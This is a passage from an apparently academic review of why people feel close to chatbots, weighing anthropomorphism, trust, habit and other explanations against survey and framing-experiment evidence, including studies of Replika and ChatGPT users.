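Habit explains why people who think little of chatbots respond to them socially at all, which explanations based on belief do not easily account for. It does not explain why Ana and Ben differ, since both have a lifetime of social practice and would have read much the same friendly phrases. If habit were the whole explanation, the link found in 2025 would have to come from some third factor. But habit might give everyone a basic level of warmth, which belief then raises or lowers. Nass and Moon's results are compatible with this, because most of them concern how people treat computers on average.

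Their case against anthropomorphism also relies on what people say they believe. Banks and Li point to studies in which people behave as though a machine has a mind but say it doesn't when asked. So the polite computer users may have seen some sort of mind in the machine while they were using it.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, asks why people feel reassured when a chatbot seems to listen, even though they accept that it has no inner life. She argues that throughout human evolution, only living bodies with needs of their own held fluent, responsive conversations, so human brains came to treat such conversation as a sign of a living body. Chatbots now produce this sign without having a body. She predicts that people's responses will depend on how fully a system reproduces such signs, regardless of what they believe about it.

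The 2025 finding that people who met nearly the same signs felt differently according to their beliefs need not contradict Macrine. She considers beliefs about whether anyone is there powerless to change those feelings. Ana's 6 out of 7 is a belief about intelligence, and Macrine accepts that language models are highly intelligent.

In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) treat habit and anthropomorphism as compatible explanations. They propose that anthropomorphism has a mindless and a mindful form, which complement each other. In their ranking of social cues, a face, a gaze, a gesture or a human-sounding voice is enough by itself to prompt a social response, whereas written language has a weaker and less reliable effect. Belief may therefore matter more with a text chatbot than with a talking robot, although Lombard and Xu think that responsiveness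 alone can also make a machine seem social.

People can also respond warmly to something without either believing it has a mind or acting out of habit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "sociomorphing" for research on social responses to things that people do not see as human. The University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* reports Tom Roberts's argument that users treat chatbots as fictional characters. In his account, they make believe that the chatbot is a loyal friend, and their affection is as real as a reader's for a character in a novel. This would explain why few people feel guilty about wiping a chatbot's memory or worry that it gets bored without them.

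Belief in a chatbot's intelligence could matter even to users who are only pretending that it is a person, since a clever chatbot is better at playing its part. If Ana thinks the chatbot is intelligent and Ben doesn't, she might feel closer to it than he does without attributing any more inner life to it. Closeness ratings alone could not distinguish her from someone who really sees the chatbot as a person. Asking both of them how they would feel about deleting it would help.

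### When something else produces both

Cox and colleagues asked participants about their belief before the chats, so the study's chats cannot have produced it. Anything already true of the participants could still have influenced both their belief and their feelings.

Earlier experience is the most obvious possible explanation for the link. Someone who has had a year of good conversations with chatbots has learned both that they are capable and that she likes talking to them. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which people who used chatbots more often, and knew them better, also found them more humanlike. Cox and colleagues list no question about earlier chatbot use. If experience is the whole explanation, the link should disappear among people who have used chatbots the same amount. Complete beginners would provide the clearest test,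 but they are becoming hard to find. Banks and Li recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum, and about 85% of their participants already used language models at least once a week.

General enthusiasm for AI would also make the belief and the feelings go together, without any particular experience behind it. Some people like new technology, and their belief that chatbots can be intelligent may be one of many favourable opinions they hold about it. If so, their other favourable opinions should predict closeness just as well, even ones unrelated to minds, such as the view that AI will be good for the economy. If belief in intelligence predicts closeness better than they do, enthusiasm alone does not explain the link.

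People who know little about how chatbots work might both overrate them and find them more magical to talk to. *The User-In-Context Framework* states that users who understand chatbots as statistical language models respond differently from those who treat them as conscious, but the research it cites for this dates from 2008, long before chatbots of this kind existed. Given what current models can do, ignorance is a better explanation for believing that chatbots can feel than for believing that they can be intelligent. Learning how chatbots work could even make people think them more intelligent but find them less magical to talk to, which would weaken the link between the belief and the feelings.

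A halo effect occurs when a good general impression spreads to particular judgements, as when people assume that a likeable colleague must also be competent. Someone who enjoys a chat may, for example, rate the chatbot as clever for that reason. The people in the 2025 conversations were asked about intelligence beforehand, so their enjoyment of the chat can't explain their answers. But Ana may already have been fond of chatbots, and that fondness could have raised both her earlier estimate of their intelligence and her ratings afterwards. The belief itself can also start a halo, if thinking that something is intelligent creates a good impression that spreads to other judgements about it. The belief then does cause the feelings, but only by making people more generous in all their ratings.

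Asking about belief before the conversation also doesn't remove the effect of a habit of agreeing with survey statements, because people with this habit agree both before and after. Researchers could check for it by adding a statement such as "chatbots are basically stupid". People with the habit would tend to agree with that too, while real believers would not. Asking beforehand may also create a small problem, because people who have just said that chatbots can be intelligent may feel it would be inconsistent to report a dull conversation with one.

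### What each explanation predicts

The surest way to separate these explanations is to randomly assign people to groups, lead each group to a different belief about a chatbot's intelligence, and have everyone use that same chatbot. Random assignment would even out experience, enthusiasm and knowledge between the groups. Researchers usually change the belief by framing, which means describing the chatbot differently to each group. But a description that calls a chatbot highly intelligent may also make it sound friendly, or hint at the answers the researcher hopes for. Framing also changes what people think of one chatbot for a few minutes, whereas their opinion of chatbots in general may have taken years to form.

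Several explanations could be true at once, so a failed prediction usually shows only that an explanation is incomplete. In the table, "belief" means the belief that chatbots are intelligent, and "feelings" means enjoyment, closeness and wanting to keep talking.

| Explanation | If belief changes and the chatbot stays the same | If the chatbot's ability changes and belief stays the same | If researchers measure belief in thinking and belief in feeling separately |
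|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Feelings change only if people also see more personality or emotion | Little change unless the chatbot also seems more human | Belief in feeling accounts for most of the link |
| Feeling understood | Closeness changes together with the sense of being understood | A better grasp of what users mean increases closeness | Thinking goes with feeling understood, feeling with being cared for |
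| Trust | Willingness to rely changes first, then closeness | A more reliable chatbot gains trust, then closeness | Thinking matters more, at least at first |
| Gain and growth | A small change that fades if the chatbot has nothing to offer | A large change, even among sceptics | Thinking goes with enrichment, feeling with bonding |
| Expectation | Higher belief helps when quality is hard to judge and hurts when failures are obvious | Failures disappoint believers most, and successes please sceptics most | Each belief affects judgements of the matching quality |
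| Social habits | No change | No change unless social cues change too | Neither belief matters |
| Earlier good experiences | No change | No specific prediction | Any link disappears among people with equal experience |
| Enthusiasm for AI | No change | No specific prediction | Both beliefs predict feelings, as do other favourable views of AI |
| Low knowledge | No change unless people also learn how chatbots work | No specific prediction | The link is stronger for belief in feeling |
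| Halo effect | No change if fondness came first; if belief creates the good impression, all ratings rise | A better chatbot gets higher ratings even for unrelated qualities | Both beliefs go with liking, with little difference between them |
| Habit of agreeing | No change | No specific prediction | Both beliefs show the link, which disappears with reversed statements |

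## Surveys of what users believe, trust and feel

Surveys can show whether people who believe a chatbot can think respond to it in the same way as people who believe it has feelings. Explanations based on anthropomorphism give more weight to belief in feelings, while those based on trust in a capable machine give more weight to belief in thinking. Because surveys measure beliefs without changing them, they cannot show that a belief causes users to feel a certain way.

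Most surveys ask about one chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Replika, and so measure perceived intelligence rather than a belief about chatbots in general.

### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people what they thought of ChatGPT's mind and recorded whether they followed its advice. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could keep their own answer or switch. About half did this before rating ChatGPT's mental states, and the rest did it afterwards.

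The advice contradicted participants on 39% of the 40 questions, and they switched their answers on 58% of those. Switching hardly improved their accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

They gained nothing by switching because the advice came from earlier participants, not ChatGPT, and those participants were right only 62.5% of the time on the same kind of question. When two equally good guessers disagree about a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching doesn't improve accuracy on average. Switching was still reasonable, since a real language model would probably have got most of these questions right. The switching rate therefore measures how willing people were to rely on ChatGPT, not whether relying on it is wise.

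People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often, by 0.31 percentage points for each extra point on the 100-point intelligence scale. Suppose Ana rates ChatGPT's intelligence at 80, Ben rates it at 40, and both think it feels nothing. Ana should switch about 12 percentage points more often than Ben, or on roughly two more of the 15 disputed questions.

Crediting ChatGPT with feelings went with slightly less switching. The coefficient of −1.04 is not comparable with the 0.31 for intelligence, because in the statistical model the effect of each rating depends on the other. The −1.04 probably describes the rare person who credits ChatGPT with almost no intelligence. When the researchers analysed each decision separately, the coefficients were about equal and opposite, at 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for feelings. In the main analysis, the evidence was also much stronger for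 the link with intelligence (p < 0.001) than for the link with feelings (p = 0.042).

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of a reliable system, but expect an emotional one to be biased or unpredictable. They add that a chatbot's capacity to feel might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health than for factual questions, such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany.

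The task seems to have had little effect on people's opinion of ChatGPT. Those who rated its intelligence after the task gave it 60, and those who rated it before gave it 58. Participants who happened to get more accurate advice did not rate it as more intelligent either, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were right. So taking the advice probably did not cause the high opinion, but a general enthusiasm for AI could have led people both to take the advice and to rate ChatGPT highly.

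In the survey, people who credited ChatGPT with more consciousness tended to use companion apps such as Replika more often, but did not use ChatGPT and similar chatbots more often. Frequent users of companion apps also took less of the advice. People who talk to chatbots for company may therefore differ from other users in what they believe about a chatbot's feelings and what they want from it.

### Replika's users and people who imagine using it

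*Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) compared 82 regular users of Replika, a companion chatbot, with 135 people who did not use one. On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), the users rated how their relationship with Replika had affected their social interactions, relationships with family and friends, and self-esteem. The non-users read a description of Replika and rated how they thought such a relationship would affect them.

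Users gave average ratings of 5.2, 4.8 and 5.6, and almost none reported harm. Non-users' averages were all close to the neutral rating of 4.

Users also saw more feeling in Replika than non-users did, rating its capacity for experience at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 2.0. But the two groups gave similar ratings for agency (3.6 and 3.9), so regular users evidently did not choose Replika, or stay with it, because they thought more highly of its ability to think. They may have seen more feeling in it from the start, or months of affectionate conversation may have persuaded them.

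Within each group, people who saw more mind in Replika reported or expected more benefit. The table shows each rating's correlation with the average of the three benefit ratings.

| Rating of Replika | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Consciousness | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Capacity to feel ("experience") | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Capacity to think ("agency") | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The researchers then put all four ratings into one model, which explained 26% of the differences between users in reported benefit. Removing human likeness lowered this to 17%. Removing agency did not make the predictions worse, so users' opinion of Replika's thinking did not help predict benefit once the model included how humanlike they found it.

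The anthropomorphism theory predicts this, since a clever chatbot should matter to people only so far as it also reminds them of a person. But human likeness is a broad idea that overlaps with the other three. Guingrich and Graziano acknowledge that it may have outperformed them because it covers more, or because people find it easier to judge than something hidden like consciousness. With only 82 users, the model also had little power to separate overlapping ratings.

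Non-users had never gained anything from Replika, yet they showed much the same correlations as users. Perhaps many people assume that a companion has to resemble a person to do any good, or perhaps some people think well of machines and rate them highly on everything. Either could explain part of the pattern among users, even if none of them benefited more because they saw a mind in Replika.

Guingrich and Graziano raise another possibility, that people with unmet social needs see a person in the chatbot because they need one. They found their users on an online forum devoted to Replika, where people who left after a bad experience are unlikely to be. They describe their results as correlational at best and planned a randomised trial to follow people over time.

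### Equal confidence, unequal affection

Heavy users of ChatGPT make a better comparison for Replika's users than people who have never tried a companion chatbot. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month.

The survey measured both cognitive trust, such as whether people would take the chatbot's advice about school and work, and affective trust, such as whether they were willing to admit their worst mistakes to it. Cognitive trust was almost the same in the two groups, averaging 4.49 for ChatGPT and 4.56 for Replika. Affective trust was much higher for Replika, averaging 5.74 compared with 4.03 for ChatGPT.

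Replika's users also felt closer to their chatbot than ChatGPT's users did, averaging 4.87 on the overlapping circles against 3.47. If the pictures are comparable with those that Gächter and colleagues used, the ChatGPT users felt nearly as close to their chatbot as people feel to a friend, and the Replika users felt closer to theirs than people feel to a friend. Both averages are well above what Cox and colleagues found after a single short chat.

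The two groups were equally confident in their chatbot's ability, so confidence cannot explain the difference in how close they felt to it. This counts against a simple version of the trust theory, in which each increase in cognitive trust brings people a little closer. It does not rule out McAllister's version, because both groups may have enough confidence for affection to develop, and something else may determine whether it does.

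Seeing a mind in the chatbot could be that something. Replika's users gave it a higher score for perceived mind (5.74 against 3.81) and a much higher score for sentience (5.43 against 2.14). The survey defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. The mind score mixes thinking with feeling, since one of its statements was that the chatbot can plan for the future.

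The groups differed in other ways, though. Replika has a face, a name and a setting for romance, while ChatGPT's makers present it mainly as an assistant. Replika's users reported more depression, had less education and lower incomes, and were more inclined to see human qualities in technology generally. Any of these differences could have contributed to their closeness. Manoli and colleagues compare the two groups' averages but do not report whether the Replika users who saw the most mind in it also had the most affective trust. That comparison would be better evidence because it would hold the product constant.

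Strong attachment to a chatbot does not seem to require a settled belief that it has feelings. Replika's users as a group felt very close to the chatbot, though only about 28% of them thought that some AI was already sentient. Among ChatGPT's users, the figure was 9%. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 of the people surveyed and found that some had formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots have "real" human qualities.

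### Predicting who will use a chatbot

To study why people take up a new technology, companies and business researchers often start from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. In this model, people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Later researchers added other beliefs, including some about a machine's mind.

In *Perceived Intelligence and Perceived Anthropomorphism of Personal Intelligent Agents* (2019), Moussawi and Koufaris developed questionnaires to measure how intelligent and how humanlike people find an assistant, and tested them with 232 experienced users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In later laboratory work with new users, both ratings helped predict whether people would adopt an assistant. Those assistants could do far less than today's chatbots, so users who called them intelligent may have had modest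 abilities in mind.

Recent surveys tend to ask about particular abilities instead. *How AI-driven chatbots shape customer satisfaction and loyalty to chatbot usage* (Rita, Vong and Correia, 2026) surveyed 282 people who had used customer-service chatbots. Customers were more satisfied if they thought the chatbot gave good information (a path coefficient of 0.41), solved problems (0.32) and understood them (0.17). Believing that it had free will, emotions or consciousness made no significant difference (0.04). Satisfied customers were much more likely to say they would keep using the chatbot and recommend it.

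Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, asked 229 American undergraduates about using chatbots to study. Students who found chatbots useful intended to use them more (path coefficient 0.39), and so did those who enjoyed them (0.25). The direct path from trust to intention was close to zero (0.08). Enjoyment was linked to intention even when students used chatbots for study, which is another reason to treat the 2025 results for enjoyment and desire to continue as partly one result.

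Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, asked 180 participants to read a sample conversation with a social chatbot, the kind people talk to for company. Participants rated how humanlike the chatbot was and said whether they planned to use such chatbots. These two answers were almost unrelated (r = 0.07). Intention to use social chatbots was correlated much more strongly with how useful participants found them (r = 0.64) and with how much support participants had from other people (r = −0.51), with those who had less support more likely to plan to use them.

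The strongest correlation, at 0.84, was with experience of social chatbots, but it may mostly reflect people describing the same habit twice. One of the statements about experience was "I would describe myself as a user of social chatbots", and anyone who agrees with that will almost certainly plan to use one. This overlap weakens the correlation as evidence that earlier good experiences explain why some people like chatbots more.

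Human likeness made little difference to these participants, although it was the best predictor of benefit in the Replika survey. This may be because the surveys asked different questions. Guingrich and Graziano asked what a relationship with Replika does or would do for a person, whereas Rüth and colleagues asked about plans. Someone can think a humanlike chatbot would be good company and still not want one, perhaps because they have enough friends.

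### Reading the path coefficients

A path coefficient is the expected difference in one rating when another is one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and the coefficient is expressed in the same unit. It holds constant the other ratings that affect the same outcome in the researchers' model. In the student survey, for example, a student who scores one standard deviation higher than another on usefulness is expected to score 0.39 standard deviations higher on intention, if their other ratings are the same.

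Holding other ratings constant can make a strong link almost disappear. Trust and intention had a correlation of 0.72 among the students, but the direct path between them was only 0.08. In the model by Pitts and Motamedi, trust also affects intention through usefulness and ease of use. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives its contribution:

- trust → usefulness → intention: 0.428 × 0.385 = 0.165
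- trust → ease of use → intention: 0.354 × 0.142 = 0.050
- trust → ease of use → usefulness → intention: 0.354 × 0.301 × 0.385 = 0.041

These add up to 0.256. The remaining 0.38 or so of the correlation arises because students who trust chatbots also tend to enjoy them and to feel that other people favour using them. If the model is right, trust itself affects intention mainly by making chatbots seem more useful.

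The researchers chose the direction of every effect in the model, so the data cannot show that the model is right. A student might equally find a chatbot useful first and trust it as a result, and a model with that effect reversed could fit the answers just as well. The students also hardly distinguished trust from usefulness. The two scales scored 0.90 on an index where 1 would mean that they measure the same thing, so the model's estimates of how much each contributes are unreliable.

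When every answer comes from one questionnaire, a habit of agreeing, a good mood or a wish to seem consistent can also raise several ratings together. If these tendencies account for 30% of the variance on each of two scales that have nothing else in common, the scales will still correlate at 0.30. Replika's perceived capacity to think correlates about that strongly with its reported benefits.

Response tendencies such as ticking high numbers throughout distort path coefficients less than simple correlations, because the other ratings in the model carry the same tendencies and partly cancel them out. If people had just been ticking high numbers, satisfaction with customer-service chatbots should also have risen with belief in the chatbots' emotions, but it hardly did once the model allowed for the other ratings.

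Some people habitually give high ratings, and recording behaviour avoids much of this problem. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to say they trusted its advice more (a correlation of 0.25) but to take it slightly less (−0.10). The first correlation may be too high because both answers are ratings. The link between perceived intelligence and taking advice is stronger evidence than most of the other links here, because a habit of giving high ratings would not make anyone change an answer about Colombia.

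### Where thinking and feeling come apart

In most of these surveys, people who rated a chatbot's abilities more highly responded to it more favourably. The link between believing a chatbot has feelings and responding favourably to it varied much more, and seems to depend on what people wanted from the chatbot.

| Response | Seeing more ability to think | Seeing more ability to feel |
|---|---|---|
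| Taking ChatGPT's advice on populations | More advice taken | Slightly less advice taken |
| Satisfaction with customer-service chatbots | More satisfied | No clear difference after allowing for ability |
| Reported social benefit of using Replika | More benefit, but none beyond what human likeness explains | More benefit |

For facts and customer service, a chatbot's ability mattered most. For companionship, how much it seemed to have feelings and resemble a person predicted people's responses at least as well as ability did. The comparison is loose because the surveys used different questions and the customer-service survey measured specific abilities rather than intelligence.

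The emotional and factual chats in the 2025 experiment fall between these cases. Belief in intelligence should have made more difference in the emotional chat if it works by making a chatbot seem able to feel, and about the same difference in both if it works by making the chatbot seem competent. Comparing the link in the two chats would help decide between these explanations, though with 127 participants only a large difference would show up.

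None of these surveys directly replicates the 2025 finding, because none measured both whether people believed chatbots in general can be intelligent and how close they felt to one after talking to it. The surveys make it plausible that this belief affects how people respond, but the best evidence for this is about reliance on advice, and people can rely on a machine without feeling close to it.

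### People who know less about AI

Low knowledge of AI is one of the possible confounders, since it could lead people both to overrate chatbots and to enjoy them more.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are more drawn to it. In a poll of 301 people, 64% expected the reverse, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, while 17% expected them to want to use it less. All 36 executives at a large European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

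The researchers mostly measured knowledge of AI with tests of 17 or 25 questions, rather than by asking people how much they knew. Across seven studies, people with lower scores were generally more receptive to AI. For example, students who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for their assignments. The same pattern appeared at the national level in a comparison of 27 countries.

People who knew less about AI thought it less capable, less ethical and more frightening than knowledgeable people did. But they were drawn to it because it seemed magical and filled them with awe. Someone who doesn't know how a program could predict which jokes people will find funny may feel that it must have a sense of humour. People can be impressed by the program's accuracy without feeling awe if they know that it finds patterns in large amounts of data.

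People who knew less about AI were keener on it only for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion. For other tasks, people who knew more were keener. A conversation about loneliness seems to need these qualities, so a companion chatbot should appeal most to people who know little about AI. Consistent with this, Manoli and colleagues found that Replika's users rated their own AI skills slightly lower than ChatGPT's users did (5.13 against 5.43). However, self-ratings are a weaker measure of skill than a test, and the two groups also differed in education.

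These results make low knowledge an unlikely explanation for the 2025 finding. It could explain the link only if people who know less about AI both rated chatbots as more intelligent and enjoyed them more. Tully and colleagues found that such people are more receptive to AI but have a lower opinion of what it can do. They measured receptivity rather than enjoyment of conversation, and perceived capability, which is not quite the same as perceived intelligence. But if the same pattern holds for enjoyment and perceived intelligence, differences in knowledge partly hide the link between them. Among people who know the same amount about AI, the difference in enjoyment between sceptics and those who believe chatbots are intelligent should then be larger than the 2025 figures suggest.

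## Experiments that change what people believe about the chatbot

Surveys cannot show that a higher opinion of chatbots makes people feel closer to them. Experiments can test this more directly by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same chatbot and comparing how close each group feels to it.

A description of the chatbot may change more than the intended belief, and people may forget the description after a few replies. An ideal experiment would strengthen people's belief that the chatbot is intelligent without changing anything else, then measure closeness after a live conversation. Most researchers have varied broader beliefs, such as whether the chatbot has a mind, is a friend or is a human being.

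### A companion with a mind and one without

Banks and Li gave their 46 participants one of two descriptions of Jackie, the Replika companion, before the fifteen-minute conversation. In the "mindless" version, Jackie drew on a database, computed its answers and simulated social functions without mind or emotion. In the "minded" version, Jackie thought, reflected, had a warm personality and offered meaningful social connections. Both groups used the same companion and could talk about whatever they liked. Many made small talk about food, hobbies or the weather, and some asked Jackie whether it had a mind.

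Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion on enrichment (feeling inspired, fulfilled or improved by the exchange) and bonding (feeling in tune with Jackie and sensing mutual care).

| Expected from Jackie (1–7) | Mindless description | Minded description | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonding | about 2.1 | about 3.0 | 0.04 |
| Enrichment | 3.16 | about 3.4 | 0.57 |

The approximate figures are calculated from other statistics that Banks and Li report. They report a bonding gap of 0.42 points, but with 23 people in each group, a gap that small would give a p value of about 0.3, not 0.04. Their comparisons of each group with the middle of the scale imply a gap of about 0.84. The error probably comes from their table, which gives the mindless group the same average (2.55) and standard deviation (1.40) as the whole sample. Subtracting the whole sample's average from the minded group's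 gives 0.42, half the true gap.

The effect on bonding was therefore larger than the paper's text suggests, although both groups remained sceptical. The effect is evidence against the theory that people respond to chatbots purely out of social habit, because if they did, the description should have made no difference.

There is weaker evidence that the description worked by changing beliefs about Jackie's mind. Banks and Li looked for signs of such beliefs in what people wrote about the conversation and found no difference between the groups. They also asked people to choose a phrase that fitted Jackie. Twelve of the 23 people who had read the minded description chose "warm, empathetic entity", compared with six of the 23 who had read the mindless one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

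Finally, they compared ratings of mind before and after the conversation. Ratings of the capacity to feel rose by 0.11 points in the minded group and fell by 0.22 in the mindless group. Ratings of the capacity to think rose by 0.52 in the minded group and 0.22 in the mindless group. Neither difference between the groups was significant, and people rated AI in general before the conversation but Jackie after it. The increases in ratings of thinking are also hard to reconcile with the sample's average, which fell from 4.24 to 3.92, though only 36 people seem to have given both ratings.

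The description changed expected bonding by 0.84 points but ratings of mind by at most about a third of a point, so something other than belief in Jackie's mind may explain part of the effect on bonding. The minded description promised a warm personality and meaningful connections, and the bonding scale measured more or less whether participants thought Jackie could provide them, so some participants may simply have answered as the description suggested. That description also said Jackie could both think and feel, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

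### The beliefs people arrived with

Banks and Li also used participants' beliefs about AI in general, held before they read anything. This comes closer to the 2025 finding, and here beliefs about thinking and feeling did go with different expectations. People who had believed AI was more able to think tended to expect more enrichment from Jackie, and people who had believed it was more able to feel tended to expect more bonding.

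The researchers had not planned this analysis. Expected enrichment and expected bonding were so closely correlated (0.78) that they used the two expectations to predict the beliefs, instead of the usual reverse. Among people who expected equal bonding, those who expected more enrichment had thought AI better at thinking (p = 0.014). Among people who expected equal enrichment, those who expected more bonding had thought it better at feeling (p = 0.004).

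If two people agree about how much AI can feel, the one who thinks it reasons better may expect more enrichment from Jackie. The published analysis makes this more likely but does not test it. Nobody assigned these beliefs at random either, so earlier experience or enthusiasm for AI could explain this result, as they could the 2025 one.

Banks and Li's suggestion about a sense of purpose comes from the same data. Among participants who found little meaning in their lives, each extra point of belief in AI's thinking went with 0.21 points more expected enrichment, though the true figure could easily be zero. Among those who found the most meaning, the figure was 0.91. But the difference between these slopes was not significant (p = 0.116), and it was the largest of eight they tested in a very small sample. They treat the suggestion as a hypothesis for later work, which seems right.

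### Five minutes of video

Describing Jackie changes what people think of Jackie, but the statement in the 2025 experiment was about chatbots in general. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) also tried to change general beliefs. They assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video.

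The three videos had the same narrator, the same introduction and the same account of how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

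People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and feeling (2.15 against 1.62) than the other groups did, but ratings of bodily states hardly differed. The video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the overall effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised these beliefs.

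General beliefs about chatbots can therefore change in five minutes, at least briefly. The change was small, though, which makes the 2025 link hard to test. If belief causes closeness, and by as much as the 2025 coefficient implies, half a point more belief should produce about 0.17 points more closeness and 0.2 points more enjoyment. People's ratings typically vary by more than a point, so an experiment with a few hundred participants could easily miss an effect that small, and one with 46 almost certainly would.

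Chen and colleagues measured viewers' trust in language models, but not how close they felt to a chatbot. People who had watched the companion video trusted the models' output less (4.31) than those who had watched the tool video (4.77), although they thought the models were better at thinking. This counts against the theory that belief in intelligence leads to closeness by way of trust, but doesn't refute it, because the companion video also raised belief that the models can feel. Colombatto and colleagues had found that people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice, so belief in feeling may have cancelled out any trust gained from belief in intelligence.

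The other two videos, the tool and machine videos, did not change beliefs about mental capacities, but they made viewers more confident about getting a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 for people who saw no video). The machine video also made viewers feel more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48).

In the follow-up, participants answered factual questions with the help of prewritten AI replies, some of which contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on the self-contradictory ones.

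### Self-government and feeling

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, avoided the problem of raising both beliefs at once. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy is not intelligence, since a very clever program may do only what its user asks. But the comparison is useful because autonomy belongs with planning and self-control on the thinking side of mind perception.

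Calling the AI sentient (able to feel) raised people's ratings of its mind, including its thinking, more than calling it autonomous (able to decide for itself) did. Calling it sentient also increased how autonomous it seemed, more than calling it autonomous increased how sentient it seemed.

Anthropomorphism can explain the 2025 finding only if people who believe a chatbot thinks also infer that it feels, which is the harder step. Pauketat and colleagues found that people do make a similar inference, since they saw the autonomous AI as somewhat more sentient. The theory can therefore still work, but it relies on the weaker of the two inferences.

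The autonomous AI also made people feel more threatened by AI in general than the sentient one did. Participants only read about a machine, and the researchers asked about threat and moral concern, not closeness. Still, a person who learns that a machine makes its own decisions could easily think it has more of a mind and want less to do with it. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw autonomous AI as more competent but less warm.

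### An "AI friend" and a "chatbot app"

In *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023) set out to compare framing a chatbot as an intelligent entity with framing it as a machine. They showed 914 people recordings of three text conversations between a user, Casey, and a chatbot, Neo. In the "intelligent" version, they introduced Neo as Casey's AI friend, who was there whenever Casey wanted to talk, and in the "machine" version, as a chatbot in an app on Casey's phone.

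The researchers then asked people how much the conversations made them want to chat with Neo, how enjoyable chatting would be and whether Neo would make a good companion. They combined the answers into one measure, which resembles the 2025 ratings of enjoyment and desire to continue. The framing had no detectable effect on this measure (p = 0.68) or on how creepy people found Neo (p = 0.29).

This isn't evidence against the 2025 link, because neither introduction described how clever Neo was. Xu and colleagues tested whether onlookers warm to a chatbot when somebody else calls it a friend, and it seems they don't. They adapted their wording from *Living up to the chatbot hype*, in which Araujo (2018) told some customers of a fictitious online flower shop that its virtual agent was "powered by artificial intelligence" and used machine learning. That is closer to a statement about ability,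 but Araujo was interested in how customers felt about the shop, not whether they felt close to the agent.

Some participants also read an explanation of how Neo worked. It covered Neo's ability to understand language and interpret emotions, the data it had learned from, and how it adapted to each user. Those who read it liked Neo slightly more (p = 0.04), found it slightly less creepy and thought it more socially intelligent. The explanation accounted for only around 1% or less of the differences between people in how much they liked Neo and how creepy they found it.

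The explanation produced a small improvement, although it should have made Neo less appealing if chatbots charm people by seeming magical. The improvement could have come from the explanation itself, from its description of Neo's abilities, which was the strongest in the experiment, or from its assurance that Neo did not record sensitive information.

Participants who reported knowing more about AI also liked Neo more (a correlation of 0.49) and thought it more socially intelligent (0.36). In this sample, unlike those of Tully and colleagues, knowledge could have raised both liking and perceived intelligence, creating a link between them like the one from 2025. The evidence is weak, though, because people rated their own familiarity with terms such as "neural network", and those who exaggerated it may well have exaggerated their other answers. More than half of the participants also said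 they worked in computing or AI.

### Kind motives and large promises

A chatbot's introduction can also describe its intentions. Banks and Li cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI* (2023). The researchers told each participant that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then let them all talk to the same AI. People who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better.

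This is an effect of perceived warmth, since nobody had said how clever the AI was. The higher performance ratings look like a halo effect, much like the extra cognitive trust people placed in Shang and colleagues' more caring chatbot. If warmth makes a chatbot seem more able, a person's opinion of its ability after a pleasant chat is poor evidence of what made the chat pleasant.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) varied how much ability people expected from a conversational assistant by introducing it with metaphors that implied more or less competence. Comparing it to a toddler, for example, implied very little. Human operators secretly wrote the assistant's replies without knowing which metaphor the user had seen, so its real ability did not depend on the metaphor.

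After using the assistant, people who had expected little competence rated it more highly than those who had expected a lot, and they were more willing to use it again. But when asked which assistants they would like to try, people were more interested in those that sounded competent and those that sounded warm.

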